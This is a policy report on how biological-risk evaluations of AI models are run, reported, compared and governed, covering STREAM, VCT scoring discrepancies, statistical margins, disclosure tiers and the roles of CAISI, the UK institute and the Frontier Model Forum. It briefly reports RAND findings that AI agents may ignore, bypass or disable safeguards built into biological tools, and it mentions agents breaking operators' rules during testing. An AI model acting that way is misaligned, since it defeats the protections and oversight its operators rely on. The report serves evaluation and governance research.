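The agents then had to operate two tools that the index had marked as high priority. One task was to reproduce calculations from a published paper, and the other was to go through the steps of redesigning a protein. The agents could do both, but most couldn't do so consistently. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes when working unaided. Giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help, so even an expert might struggle to guess what an agent needs to know.

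These results show that agents can start to use such tools, but not that they can design anything dangerous. RAND did no laboratory work and didn't check whether the redesigned proteins would function. It scored the steps the agents took, which was a sensible way to separate the agents' skill from the quality of the tool. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* is a benchmark that tests agents on a longer protein design workflow, which involves several specialised models.

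Testing every combination is impossible. Seven agents and 57 tools make 399 pairs of one agent and one tool, and 11,172 combinations if each agent can use any two tools together. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recognises the problem and suggests research into which models someone could combine to achieve a particular capability of concern.

Evaluators could start by testing the biological model and the agent separately. Testing the biological model with expert users shows the most it can currently do, and testing the agent on a few harmless tools shows whether it can operate this kind of software. Evaluators would then test the two together only if the biological model had a capability of concern and the agent could operate similar tools. This approach would miss cases where several harmless-looking tools are dangerous in combination, so evaluators should also try a few longer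 workflows on harmless stand-ins.

Safeguards on biological tools need to be tested with the AI agents that might use them, even if the tools' capabilities can be tested alone. The Frontier Model Forum cites RAND experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable protections built into a biological tool, so a tool that blocks a human user might not stop an agent. Each new agent could also make old tools easier to use. It therefore makes more sense to repeat the combined tests when a leading language model comes out than to ask hundreds of academic groups to retest their tools. The models' developers are also better able to pay for the tests.

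## What must be reported before two results can be compared?

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), exactly the same as an earlier model, o1. When SecureBio tested both models, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) explain the discrepancy in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question, whereas SecureBio requires them to find every correct answer. Both models may have been near the highest score the easier version allowed, which would have hidden o3's improvement. (OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the answer format may not explain the whole gap.)

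OpenAI's score of 59% for o1 and SecureBio's score of 44% for o3 are both correct, but they come from effectively different tests with the same name. Comparing them directly would make the newer model look much worse at virology.

### How one model gets several scores

The number of attempts can matter even more than the answer format. A model that gets a question right 30% of the time will average 30% over five attempts. If the evaluator gives credit when any of the five answers is right, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. (This assumes that the attempts are independent. Models often repeat their mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.) The 83% is closer to what an expert could get from the model, because an expert may recognise the right answer among five, while a novice who can't tell them apart would get about 30%.

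Evaluators can also raise a score through "elicitation", such as rewriting the prompt, providing tools like web search or letting the model reason for longer. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite research in which one such technique improved a model's results enough to rival those of a significantly larger model. A gap between two developers' scores may therefore only show that one of them put more effort into elicitation.

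Safeguards usually lower a score, but in OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards beat the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. Training the model to stop refusing may have damaged its other abilities. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a version without safeguards shows the most a model can do.

The score for free-text answers also depends on the grader. Many evaluators use another AI model to grade, and researchers have found that these models can recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously. A rigid answer key can also reject correct answers, such as those given in different units.

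### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports") in August 2025 as a checklist of what developers should disclose about such tests. A model report, also called a system card, is the document a developer publishes about a new model's testing. STREAM is a voluntary proposal by researchers from several organisations, including SecureBio, METR and GovAI. Version 1 covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, so uplift studies and red-teaming would need extra items.

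The three lead authors separately expanded an earlier checklist by their colleague Luca Righetti of GovAI, then merged their drafts. They revised the merged version after comments from 23 outside experts in government, AI companies, universities and non-profits. Five people also used a late draft to mark two real model reports, to see whether their marks would agree, and the team reworded items in response.

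The final version has 28 items in six groups.

| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 items) | The capability and threat model the test concerns; which scores would show that the capability is present or absent; an example question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how well they agreed; for an AI grader, which model it was, its instructions and whether anyone checked its marks |
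| Elicitation (3) | The exact version of the model; the safeguards in place; the prompts, tools and other methods used to get its best performance |
| Performance (3) | The average or best score; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | For a human baseline, who took part, how they scored and what time and resources they had; without one, the reason and another point of comparison |
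| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; what results would have changed it; a forecast of near-term performance; how long staff had to consider the results; any notable disagreements |

Each item has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version worth a whole point. For the margin of error, for example, the developer gets half a point for giving the margin and a full point for also stating how many times it ran the test.

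Reporting which scores would count as evidence is useful because many tests, like WMDP, give good evidence in only one direction. In the team's hypothetical example, a score below 60% on an easy multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill, while a higher score only means that more testing is needed. The developer should choose these ranges before running the test.

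For construction and grading, a developer must explain how it changed somebody else's test and, if it used only some of the questions, how it chose them. Explaining the changes would have warned readers about o3's 59% result, although OpenAI could hardly have explained a departure from SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published that method only after OpenAI's report.

To get full marks for elicitation, a report must include details such as example prompts and limits on how long the model could work. For performance, the team expects the average and best scores to be the most informative pair. The best score matters because a single dangerous answer could do harm even if the average answer is useless. Developers must also include any human baseline in the report itself, even if the test's creators have already published it.

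The last and most unusual group includes how long staff had to think about the results, because they had only hours or days before some past releases. It also includes a forecast, which should cover the next three to six months, or the next 12 to 24 months for a model with open weights, since developers can't withdraw those models.

STREAM assesses only how well a developer describes its tests, so a clear account of a bad test could get full marks. It also gives every item equal weight, so omitting a forecast lowers the score as much as omitting the model version, even though readers can compare two results without a forecast but not without knowing which models were tested.

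### Three company reports

Reed and two colleagues, all of whom had worked on STREAM, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the reviewers assessed most of the tests separately. All three then met to settle disagreements, and they invited the companies to object.

They counted 23 criteria, presumably because several of the 28 items are alternatives. For eight of the 23, at least one report fully met the criterion on at least one test. For another eight, the best report met it only partly, and for the remaining seven, no report met it at all.

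Results for single tests were worse. Google's report met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to any one test, and Anthropic's at most 11 of 23, even counting criteria met only partly. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols but 8 of 22 for one with long written answers about biological risk.

The companies left out different information. For the VCT, Google gave a margin of error but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human score but no margin of error. Each could have improved its report by adding what the others included, often by taking a sentence or two from the paper that introduced the test.

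None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or a clear statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. An example would have been most useful for Anthropic's private test of bioweapons knowledge, because readers learned that it had 33 questions but not whether they required planning or only recall.

Reed and colleagues also show how easily a comparison can go wrong. To demonstrate the value of a human baseline, they added experts' scores to Google's chart for six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. But as their caption acknowledges, the experts took a harder version of the VCT than Gemini did. The experts had to find every correct answer, while Gemini's questions had only one, so the VCT comparison makes the model look better than it should.

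The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so the low marks don't show that they would refuse to follow it. Other companies' reports were probably worse, because Reed and colleagues chose unusually detailed ones. They also thought reporting was improving, so somebody should repeat the exercise on reports from 2026.

### How big a difference counts?

Even if two developers test their models in exactly the same way, a small difference between the scores may be chance. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

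margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

where p is the share of questions the model got right and n is the number of questions. Take a score of 55% on the VCT's 322 questions:

- 0.55 × 0.45 is 0.2475.
- Dividing by 322 gives about 0.00077, and the square root of that is 0.0277.
- Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points.

The range is therefore roughly 50% to 60%. The same score has a margin of about 9.8 points on 100 questions and about 17 points on 33 questions, the length of Anthropic's private test. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

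This formula assumes that the questions are a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions, that each is marked simply right or wrong, and that a model's result on one question doesn't help predict its result on another. The VCT doesn't fully meet any of these assumptions. SecureBio had filtered out the easier questions, and many of the experts wrote several questions each. If a model does better on one expert's questions than on another's, the test contains less information than 322 independent questions would. With five or six questions per expert and a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure) between results on questions by the same expert, the margin would rise from 5.4 to about 6.6 points.

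The margin also accounts only for sampling error. It leaves out the effects of a faulty answer key, weak prompts or a different answer format, so no one could have used it to anticipate the 15-point gap between o3's two scores.

According to NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, evaluators should decide which of two quantities they are estimating. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalised accuracy as its performance on all the similar questions that could have been in the test.

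The margin of error depends on which kind of accuracy is reported. If a model gave identical answers every time, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 55%, with no margin. Its generalised accuracy would still be uncertain by 5.4 points, because other questions might have suited it better or worse. The simple formula is valid for generalised accuracy but makes the margin for benchmark accuracy too wide. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, as NIST points out. Biosecurity evaluators will nearly always want generalised accuracy, because someone planning an attack won't ask exactly those 322 questions. Benchmark accuracy is enough for checking whether an update has changed a model's performance on a test.

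NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate method, a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It tested the method on 22 language models and three general benchmarks. The method gives narrower margins but needs more assumptions. It can also expose problems with the questions. In one set of science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models. Anyone who builds a biology test around experts' judgements of difficulty should check for the same problem.

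When two models take the same test, an easier way to get a more precise comparison is to compare their results on each question. SecureBio's VCT scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were 52.0% and about 54%, a difference of roughly six questions. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a margin of error of nearly 8 points on the difference. But because the models answered the same questions, an evaluator can ignore those that both got right or both got wrong. If, to use invented numbers, only the newer model got 20 of the questions right and only the older one got another 14 right, the difference is 1.9 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5. That still isn't evidence of improvement, but the estimate is more than twice as precise. This method requires results for each question, which developers could share without publishing the questions.

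### General guidance on benchmarks

A biology standard could build on NIST AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks for language models. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. No final version is known. NIST was still asking which of the practices were established and which were only emerging.

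In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argue that the draft should require repeated runs rather than treat them mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. They tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that agents often succeeded at a task once and then failed it under the same conditions. Rewording a task without changing its meaning could also make agents fail.

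The Princeton researchers are mostly concerned with whether businesses can rely on an agent, but their point also matters for misuse. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. One always fails the same 30%, while the other has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If each agent gets a second try at the tasks it fails, the first still succeeds on 70% but the second succeeds on 91%. The second agent's unpredictability is a nuisance to a business, but it makes the agent more dangerous than its average score suggests when an attacker can check the results and try again.

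In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on NIST's draft. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks, and it doesn't cover red-teaming, uplift studies or the interpretation of results.

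Evaluators should always score every model's answers in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know the most that two models can do may need a different prompt for each, because a prompt that suits one can make the other look incapable. So a biology standard shouldn't simply require identical prompts, but it could require evaluators to put similar effort into each model and record what they tried.

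The settings to record include how long the model could reason, how many attempts it had, whether its safeguards were on and which company hosted it. The host matters because some providers compress models to save money, and a compressed model may perform worse.

The network also warns evaluators not to improve their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, a mistake it calls one of the most common and consequential. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test. On the VCT, that would leave only 64 to 97 questions for the final test, with a margin of error of roughly 10 to 12 points. The network says the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. Most biology benchmarks are short, so it would be better to tune on a few dozen questions or on a different benchmark.

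### Publishing enough without publishing too much

Some details that readers need to judge a biology test could also help an attacker. STREAM therefore lets developers leave sensitive details out of the public report if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by who should see it. The public would get the research question, general methods, main findings, limitations and at least one example question, with hazardous details removed. Trusted governments, researchers and other developers would also get the full threat models, detailed methods and the techniques used to improve the model's performance. The model's specific weaknesses, private test questions and the data used to train the model for biology would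 stay with the developer and the few others who need them to make a decision.

The Forum and STREAM agree about example questions but not about elicitation, which STREAM says developers should describe publicly in detail. The Forum reports that many of its experts also favoured publication, but too few for a consensus. Withholding these details is a problem because elicitation is one of the main reasons that scores differ. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers publish how many hours they spent on elicitation and the general kinds of tools they used. Hours are a crude measure of effort, but they would show whether one developer spent a day and another two months.

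The Forum also lets the amount of disclosure depend on the result. Some of its experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish only the overall level of risk. That makes sense for any single report, but readers would then have the least information about the most dangerous models. They might also start to take a sudden lack of detail as a sign of a bad result. A standard could reduce both problems by requiring developers to publish a few items whatever the result, such as the model version, number of attempts and safeguards.

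Models may also have seen public questions in training, a problem that secret questions solve. In July 2026, NIST launched a voluntary programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data that developers haven't seen. Its first tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't test biological risk, but a similar arrangement could be useful for that. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, outside researchers can contribute data and tasks, and NIST scores all the models the same way. NIST has also cautioned against reading too much into the early results, because there are so few tasks.

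Outsiders can't check the questions in a secret test, so NIST or another host could have independent experts review a sample and publish their judgement. The host would also need to replace questions regularly, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers could in principle record them.

A developer can also let outsiders read the whole report, including the parts it keeps from the public. Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* reports that SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and described its review as the first of its kind. Anthropic's report treats the production of novel weapons as a distinct threat model and assesses its risk separately. A reviewer with full access can check whether the redacted evidence supports each assessment, which readers of the public version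 cannot do.

Such a review can find problems with a developer's argument. METR reviewed a different section of the same report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR had access to unpublished material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that argument. METR also published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on how the two versions differed.

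However, access to one company's evidence doesn't make its scores comparable with another's. A comparison would require reviewers to check the same items at each company and state publicly which ones they had seen.

### A baseline across borders

NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, launched a working group in 2026 to agree internationally on such items. Its members come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that develop or run biological capability evaluations, and SecureBio provides technical advice. Agreement would be valuable because a government may have to rely on a test run abroad, especially for an open-weight model.

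The group plans to compare published methods, then produce shared terms and minimum reporting rules. It also wants to work out when two results can be compared and to separate what a test shows about a capability from what it implies about risk. The rules would be voluntary, and the launch announcement gives no dates for them.

A minimum baseline could be much shorter than STREAM if its only purpose was comparison. Imagine two developers that report these invented results on the VCT:

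| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 60% | 52% |
| Questions | 101, text only | all 322 |
| Answer format | every correct option | every correct option |
| Attempts | best of five | average of five |
| Safeguards | off | on |
| Tools | web search | none |

Model A's lead of eight points could come from any of four differences in the testing, and its margin of error is nearly ten points even if the simple formula applies. Nobody could rank the models from these results, but the table shows what the developers would have to do to compare them. If Model A's developer has kept all five answers to each question, it can work out the average without rerunning the test. If Model B's developer has kept its results for each question, it can calculate a score for the text-only questions. The developers would then have to retest at least one of the models to match the safeguards and tools.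 A baseline should therefore require developers to keep their full records as well as publish the summary.

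## Who should write the standard, run the tests and check the results?

Besides drafting the document, a standard creates five jobs: choosing the threats, writing the test items, running the tests, reviewing the results and setting the limits. For now, a developer can do all five for its own model. CSIS describes an Anthropic trial of whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people plan a biological attack and acquire what they needed. The trial's threshold for a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse was a score of 80%. One Anthropic employee scored 91% with the model, but the participants' average was below 80%. Whether the model reached the threshold depends on whether the best score or the average counts, and Anthropic, which wanted to sell the model, made that choice. It reported the average and doesn't seem to have hidden the 91%, but outsiders might still want someone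 else to decide which score counts.

### What each contributor knows and wants

AI developers know how they trained a model and which prompts and tools make it perform best. They can test it during training, months before anyone else sees it. They also want to release it, so they have a reason to prefer tests it will pass. A large developer might also favour tests that are too expensive for its smaller rivals, so its support for a demanding standard doesn't prove good faith. CSIS cites Vice President J.D. Vance's warning that heavy regulation crushes start-ups while big companies can afford to comply.

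Biotechnology firms know what it takes to turn a design into a physical product, including which DNA orders a supplier would question and how often automated experiments fail. Some also build biological AI models. Each kind of firm may prefer rules that apply to others. For example, a DNA supplier could support strict tests of AI models, while a company that builds those models could call for stricter screening of DNA orders.

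Academic biologists are good at writing realistic questions because they spend much of their time fixing failed experiments. Writing the questions is slow, however. For the BioTIER benchmark, SecureBio's experts had to reach a consensus on every prompt in three rounds of review. Academics gain nothing from a chatbot's launch, but they have their own conflicts of interest, because they want to publish freely and some of them build biological AI models that would have to follow the standard.

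They also lack access. In November 2026, New York launched what Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* calls the first state-run AI testing programme in the United States. More than 80 scientists will contribute through a centre at Binghamton University. They will be more independent than most evaluators but will know less about the models, because they can study only what companies disclose publicly. They can't test an unreleased model or one without its safeguards.

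Security agencies have unique information about who has tried to obtain biological weapons and what stopped them. But outsiders can't check their judgement, and an agency is likely to get more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. Measurement institutes such as NIST know how to make a test give the same result whoever runs it, and they have no product to sell. However, they depend on the government of the day for money and instructions.

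Non-profit evaluators such as SecureBio and METR know about both AI and particular risks. They depend on developers for access, which gives them an incentive to soften criticism, but they also need funding from donors who are worried about AI, which gives them an incentive to emphasise the risks. There are also very few of them. SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test, has tested OpenAI's models before release, contributed to the STREAM reporting checklist, reviewed Anthropic's risk report and advises the NTI–Concordia working group. None of this is improper, but a blind spot among SecureBio's staff could affect every stage of the process.

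Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, have established procedures for agreeing on and revising standards, and governments and buyers in many countries recognise the results. But the process is slow, and organisations that can afford to send people to years of meetings have the most influence. To speed it up, NIST (2026) plans to write full first drafts, called "zero drafts", with public input and then submit them to a standards body. It has released outlines of two, one on testing and evaluating AI and one on documenting datasets and models. A biology standard could be developed in the same way.

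The table gives one way to divide the work.

| Task | Who should lead | Main thing to guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing threats | Security agencies, with academic biologists | Secret reasons that nobody can challenge |
| Writing test items | Academic biologists and non-profit evaluators, with advice from biotechnology firms | Developers seeing the final items |
| Running tests | Developers during training, then an outside evaluator before release | Too little effort to get the model's best performance |
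| Reviewing results | Specialists who neither wrote nor ran the tests | Reviewers who need the developer's goodwill |
| Setting limits | Government, with advice from all the others | Limits that change with political favour |
| Drafting the standard | A measurement institute, then a formal standards body | A text that is out of date when it appears |

### How the American arrangement works

The United States already has a version of this division, with CAISSI in the central role. In May 2026, CAISSI, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements, which Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identifies as 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The five developers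 do not include Meta, although Tom's Hardware says the agreements cover every major American developer. None of the five mainly develops biological AI models, although Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold.

The agreements let the government test models before and after release. As of May, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST says developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Under the centre's memoranda of understanding, companies also waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break the remaining safeguards. The two sides share results confidentially, which probably makes companies more willing to hand over a dangerous model, but the public can't tell how many of the evaluations covered biology or what they found.

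CAISI also chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). According to NIST, its other members as of March 2026 were the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Their staff can take part in evaluations, and CAISI passes the findings to the agencies that need them. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, so an agency could presumably base a test on secret intelligence without showing it to the company. Without such an arrangement, either the tests would leave out what the agencies know or the agencies would have to test models by themselves.

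Other outsiders take part through research agreements and a consortium. The research agreements give CAISSI access to private benchmarks, and CAISSI's partners include SecureBio, RAND, METR, Scale AI and several universities. CSIS has sensibly recommended that Congress fund CAISSI in proportion to its responsibilities, but readers should know that CSIS is also a partner.

The consortium has more than 290 member organisations. ExecutiveGov reports that one of the consortium's task groups recently commented on guidance that CAISSI wrote with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidance is about AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing. A biology group could comment on a draft standard in the same way, but it would not decide what the standard says, and a biologist with no security clearance would still have no say over the classified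 part.

### Money, law and politics

The arrangement has no basis in law. Developers joined voluntarily, and a future commerce secretary could shrink the centre or change its purpose. In June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with at most $10 million that Congress provided for 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed amendments to provide $100 million and to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers.

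No final vote on the bill is known as of early December 2026, and it will lapse unless it passes before a new Congress takes over in January. Obernolte had also been working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a wider AI bill that would put the centre into law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she and Obernolte wrote together, and may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both houses, so Congress may still put the centre into law, but perhaps without the bipartisan support it had in June.

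The centre can borrow staff from other agencies and tests from its partners, but its annual budget of $10 million wouldn't pay for many experiments of its own. A laboratory trial like Active Site's, at $1.9 million, would use 19% of that budget. The larger trial needed to detect a doubling in novices' success from a low starting point would use up to 80%. The centre also has to cover chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the security of AI agents.

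The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to take the job, but held it for only four days. Tom's Hardware, citing The Washington Post, reports that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quotes an official explaining that the appointment had always been interim. NIST's director has run the centre since.

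Burns's case shows how hard it is to write a rule about conflicts of interest. He had given up his shares, which is the usual remedy, and it wasn't enough. Most people who know how to test leading models have worked for a company that makes them, so the government will exclude many of the best candidates if it bars anyone who has ever worked for a developer. If officials apply that rule only to companies they dislike, it has little to do with independence.

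By November, the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on AI systems had suddenly stopped. Two anonymous former officials also said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. Agencies that receive unpublished findings can still use them, but nobody else can use them to check the method.

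The centre also has competing purposes. NIST says its aims include national security testing, supporting the adoption of American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, and Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* reports that Fall was involved in talks with the company about restoring access to two of its models. The centre could come under pressure to be lenient with an American company competing against a Chinese one, or harsh with an American company that is out of favour. There is no evidence that either pressure has affected a biology result, but such evidence wouldn't be available because the results are unpublished.

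In November, two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a bill that would move pre-release reviews, including those for biological weapons, to the NSA. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is probably right about the clearances. But the NSA specialises in communications and cyber security, so it would need outside biologists, most likely from the agencies and non-profits that CAISSI already works with.

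### DualChem as a trial run

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that CAISSI and Scale AI released in October 2026, is the clearest example so far of a government and a company building a test together. They announced the partnership in February 2025 as a cooperative research and development agreement. Under such an agreement, the government can contribute staff, facilities and knowledge but can't pay its partner, so Scale presumably covered its own costs.

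FedScoop's account of the work comes mainly from Scale. When Scale asked which area of national security to start with, the government chose chemistry. The government contributed knowledge of the risks and the ability to bring people together, and Scale contributed experience in building tests. Experts compiled the 600 questions, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so that either a legitimate chemist or someone with bad intentions might ask them. Scale and CAISI have kept the data private.

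Scale then tested about 30 leading models. They typically got about 50% of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. With 600 questions, the simple margin of error is about four points, so the gap between a typical model and the best ones is unlikely to be due to chance. Models often rated the seriousness of a question's potential for misuse differently from experts. They usually answered even the questions they identified as dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when they rated the risk high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

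That last finding suggests a test for biology. An evaluator could ask a model to rate the risk and benefit of a request, and separately check whether it answers. If its ratings are wrong, the model needs to learn more about what is dangerous. If they are right and it answers a dangerous request anyway, the developer needs to change how the model acts on its ratings. The test could use the existing expert labels for BioTIER's three sets of prompts. Scale also has experience in biology, since researchers from Scale, SecureBio and elsewhere ran the large uplift study on computer-based tasks (Zhang and colleagues).

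The division of labour should carry over as well. Government picks the threat, another organisation builds the test, independent experts review the questions, and nobody gives the questions to developers. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says the company could do this "over and over again" in other fields, which is also a sales pitch. He says government should interpret the results and make policy, which is a sensible limit on Scale's role.

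Questions, scores and severity scales can't simply be reused between chemical and biological evaluations. The harm from a chemical depends heavily on how much of it someone can make, but for a contagious pathogen, a question about how it spreads may matter more than one about production. Living material is also less predictable than most chemicals, so written answers are a poorer guide to success in the laboratory.

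DualChem scores the models' own answers, not the work of people using them, so it also doesn't measure uplift, though Sehwag says the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get.

A biology version of the project should be faster. The original took about 20 months from the announcement to the benchmark, and biology benchmarks can become too easy within a year or two. Scale also builds testing tools for private customers, not only governments, so it may have business with some of the companies whose models it scores. A biology version should state which of those companies are the tester's customers and have somebody else repeat a sample of the tests.

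### Britain's two organisations

Britain has assigned testing and biosecurity research to separate organisations. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models. In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for it, Eastern Eye reports, though it's unclear how many years that covers. The institute's annual budget was already about eight times the $10 million for its American counterpart, CAISI, according to AP.

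The new AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit. Its first projects are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Model evaluation isn't among them. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds biological AI models, will collaborate on research.

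For work on countermeasures, this is mostly a good deal. The lab gets tools it couldn't otherwise afford, and a vaccine works just as well if OpenAI's credits helped pay for its design. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and using them ties the lab's methods to those companies' models, but neither is a serious problem.

If the lab later started evaluating models, the same funding would be a serious problem. Up to two-thirds of its £300 million would have come from two companies whose products it was judging, and one of them could threaten to withdraw the model access that other projects relied on. The Cabinet Office plans a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities, which could improve the lab's science but would not make it less dependent on the companies. Leaving evaluation to the publicly funded institute avoids the problem.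 The lab and the institute should still talk, because people who develop countermeasures know which changes to a pathogen would be hardest to defend against, and that knowledge could help evaluators choose what to test.

### The industry's own forum

The Frontier Model Forum offers a way to develop standards that doesn't depend on any government. Its *AI-Bio Workstream* describes a biology programme that aims for a shared understanding of threat models, tests and safeguards, and for common approaches to the thresholds at which companies should act. The programme relies heavily on biosecurity experts at member companies and also consults outside scientists. Experts review each document before the Forum publishes it, because a paper about AI and biological threats could give someone ideas for misuse.

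The Forum is useful because it lets rival companies exchange sensitive information. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model, for example, may want to warn the others without publishing the finding. Sharing a test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, also means that each company doesn't have to develop its own. The Forum can act faster than a standards body because far fewer organisations have to agree.

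But its members make the models that the standard would cover. When the Forum works by consensus, the most reluctant participants have the most influence. That may be why it didn't recommend publishing full details of elicitation, although many of its experts were in favour. Outsiders also can't tell whether the Forum withheld a detail because it was hazardous or because it was embarrassing. The Forum therefore shouldn't decide what limits are strict enough. It should supply threat information and methods to whoever writes the standard, and its members should be free to adopt stricter limits than the law requires.

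### Should developers or governments be in charge?

Critics sometimes underrate the case for leaving most of the testing to developers. Developers have the model, the computing power and the staff, and they can run a test every week during training. They have also published results that were bad for business. In July 2025, OpenAI chose to treat its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, as a precaution, and tightened its safeguards. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that the company does not oppose all outside scrutiny.

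But all of this depends on the company continuing to want to do it. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* calls companies' own frameworks and red-teaming useful, but warns that they follow no common standard and are vulnerable to competitive pressure. A company that is losing customers to a less careful rival has a reason to shorten its tests or choose easier ones. Without lying, it can stop looking for better prompts a week early or report the average score instead of the best.

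Governments know more than companies do about the threats, can compare models from several companies and, if legislators agree, can make testing compulsory. But CAISI has little money and no permanent director, and it is unclear how independent it is of the White House. The shortage of money and staff is the easiest of these problems to fix, as Britain's spending suggests. Political independence is harder to secure, because even a well-funded centre has to report to someone.

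Having both developers and governments test a model doesn't remove the weaknesses of either. If a developer chooses an easy test and the government tester has no time to build a harder one, both will report that the model is fine. The best protection is to make the choices that could bias a result before anyone knows the result. Active Site's laboratory trial is a good example. The Frontier Model Forum helped to pay for it, and the result suited the Forum's members, but the trial was registered in advance and used independent random assignment, so the funding is a much weaker reason to doubt the result.

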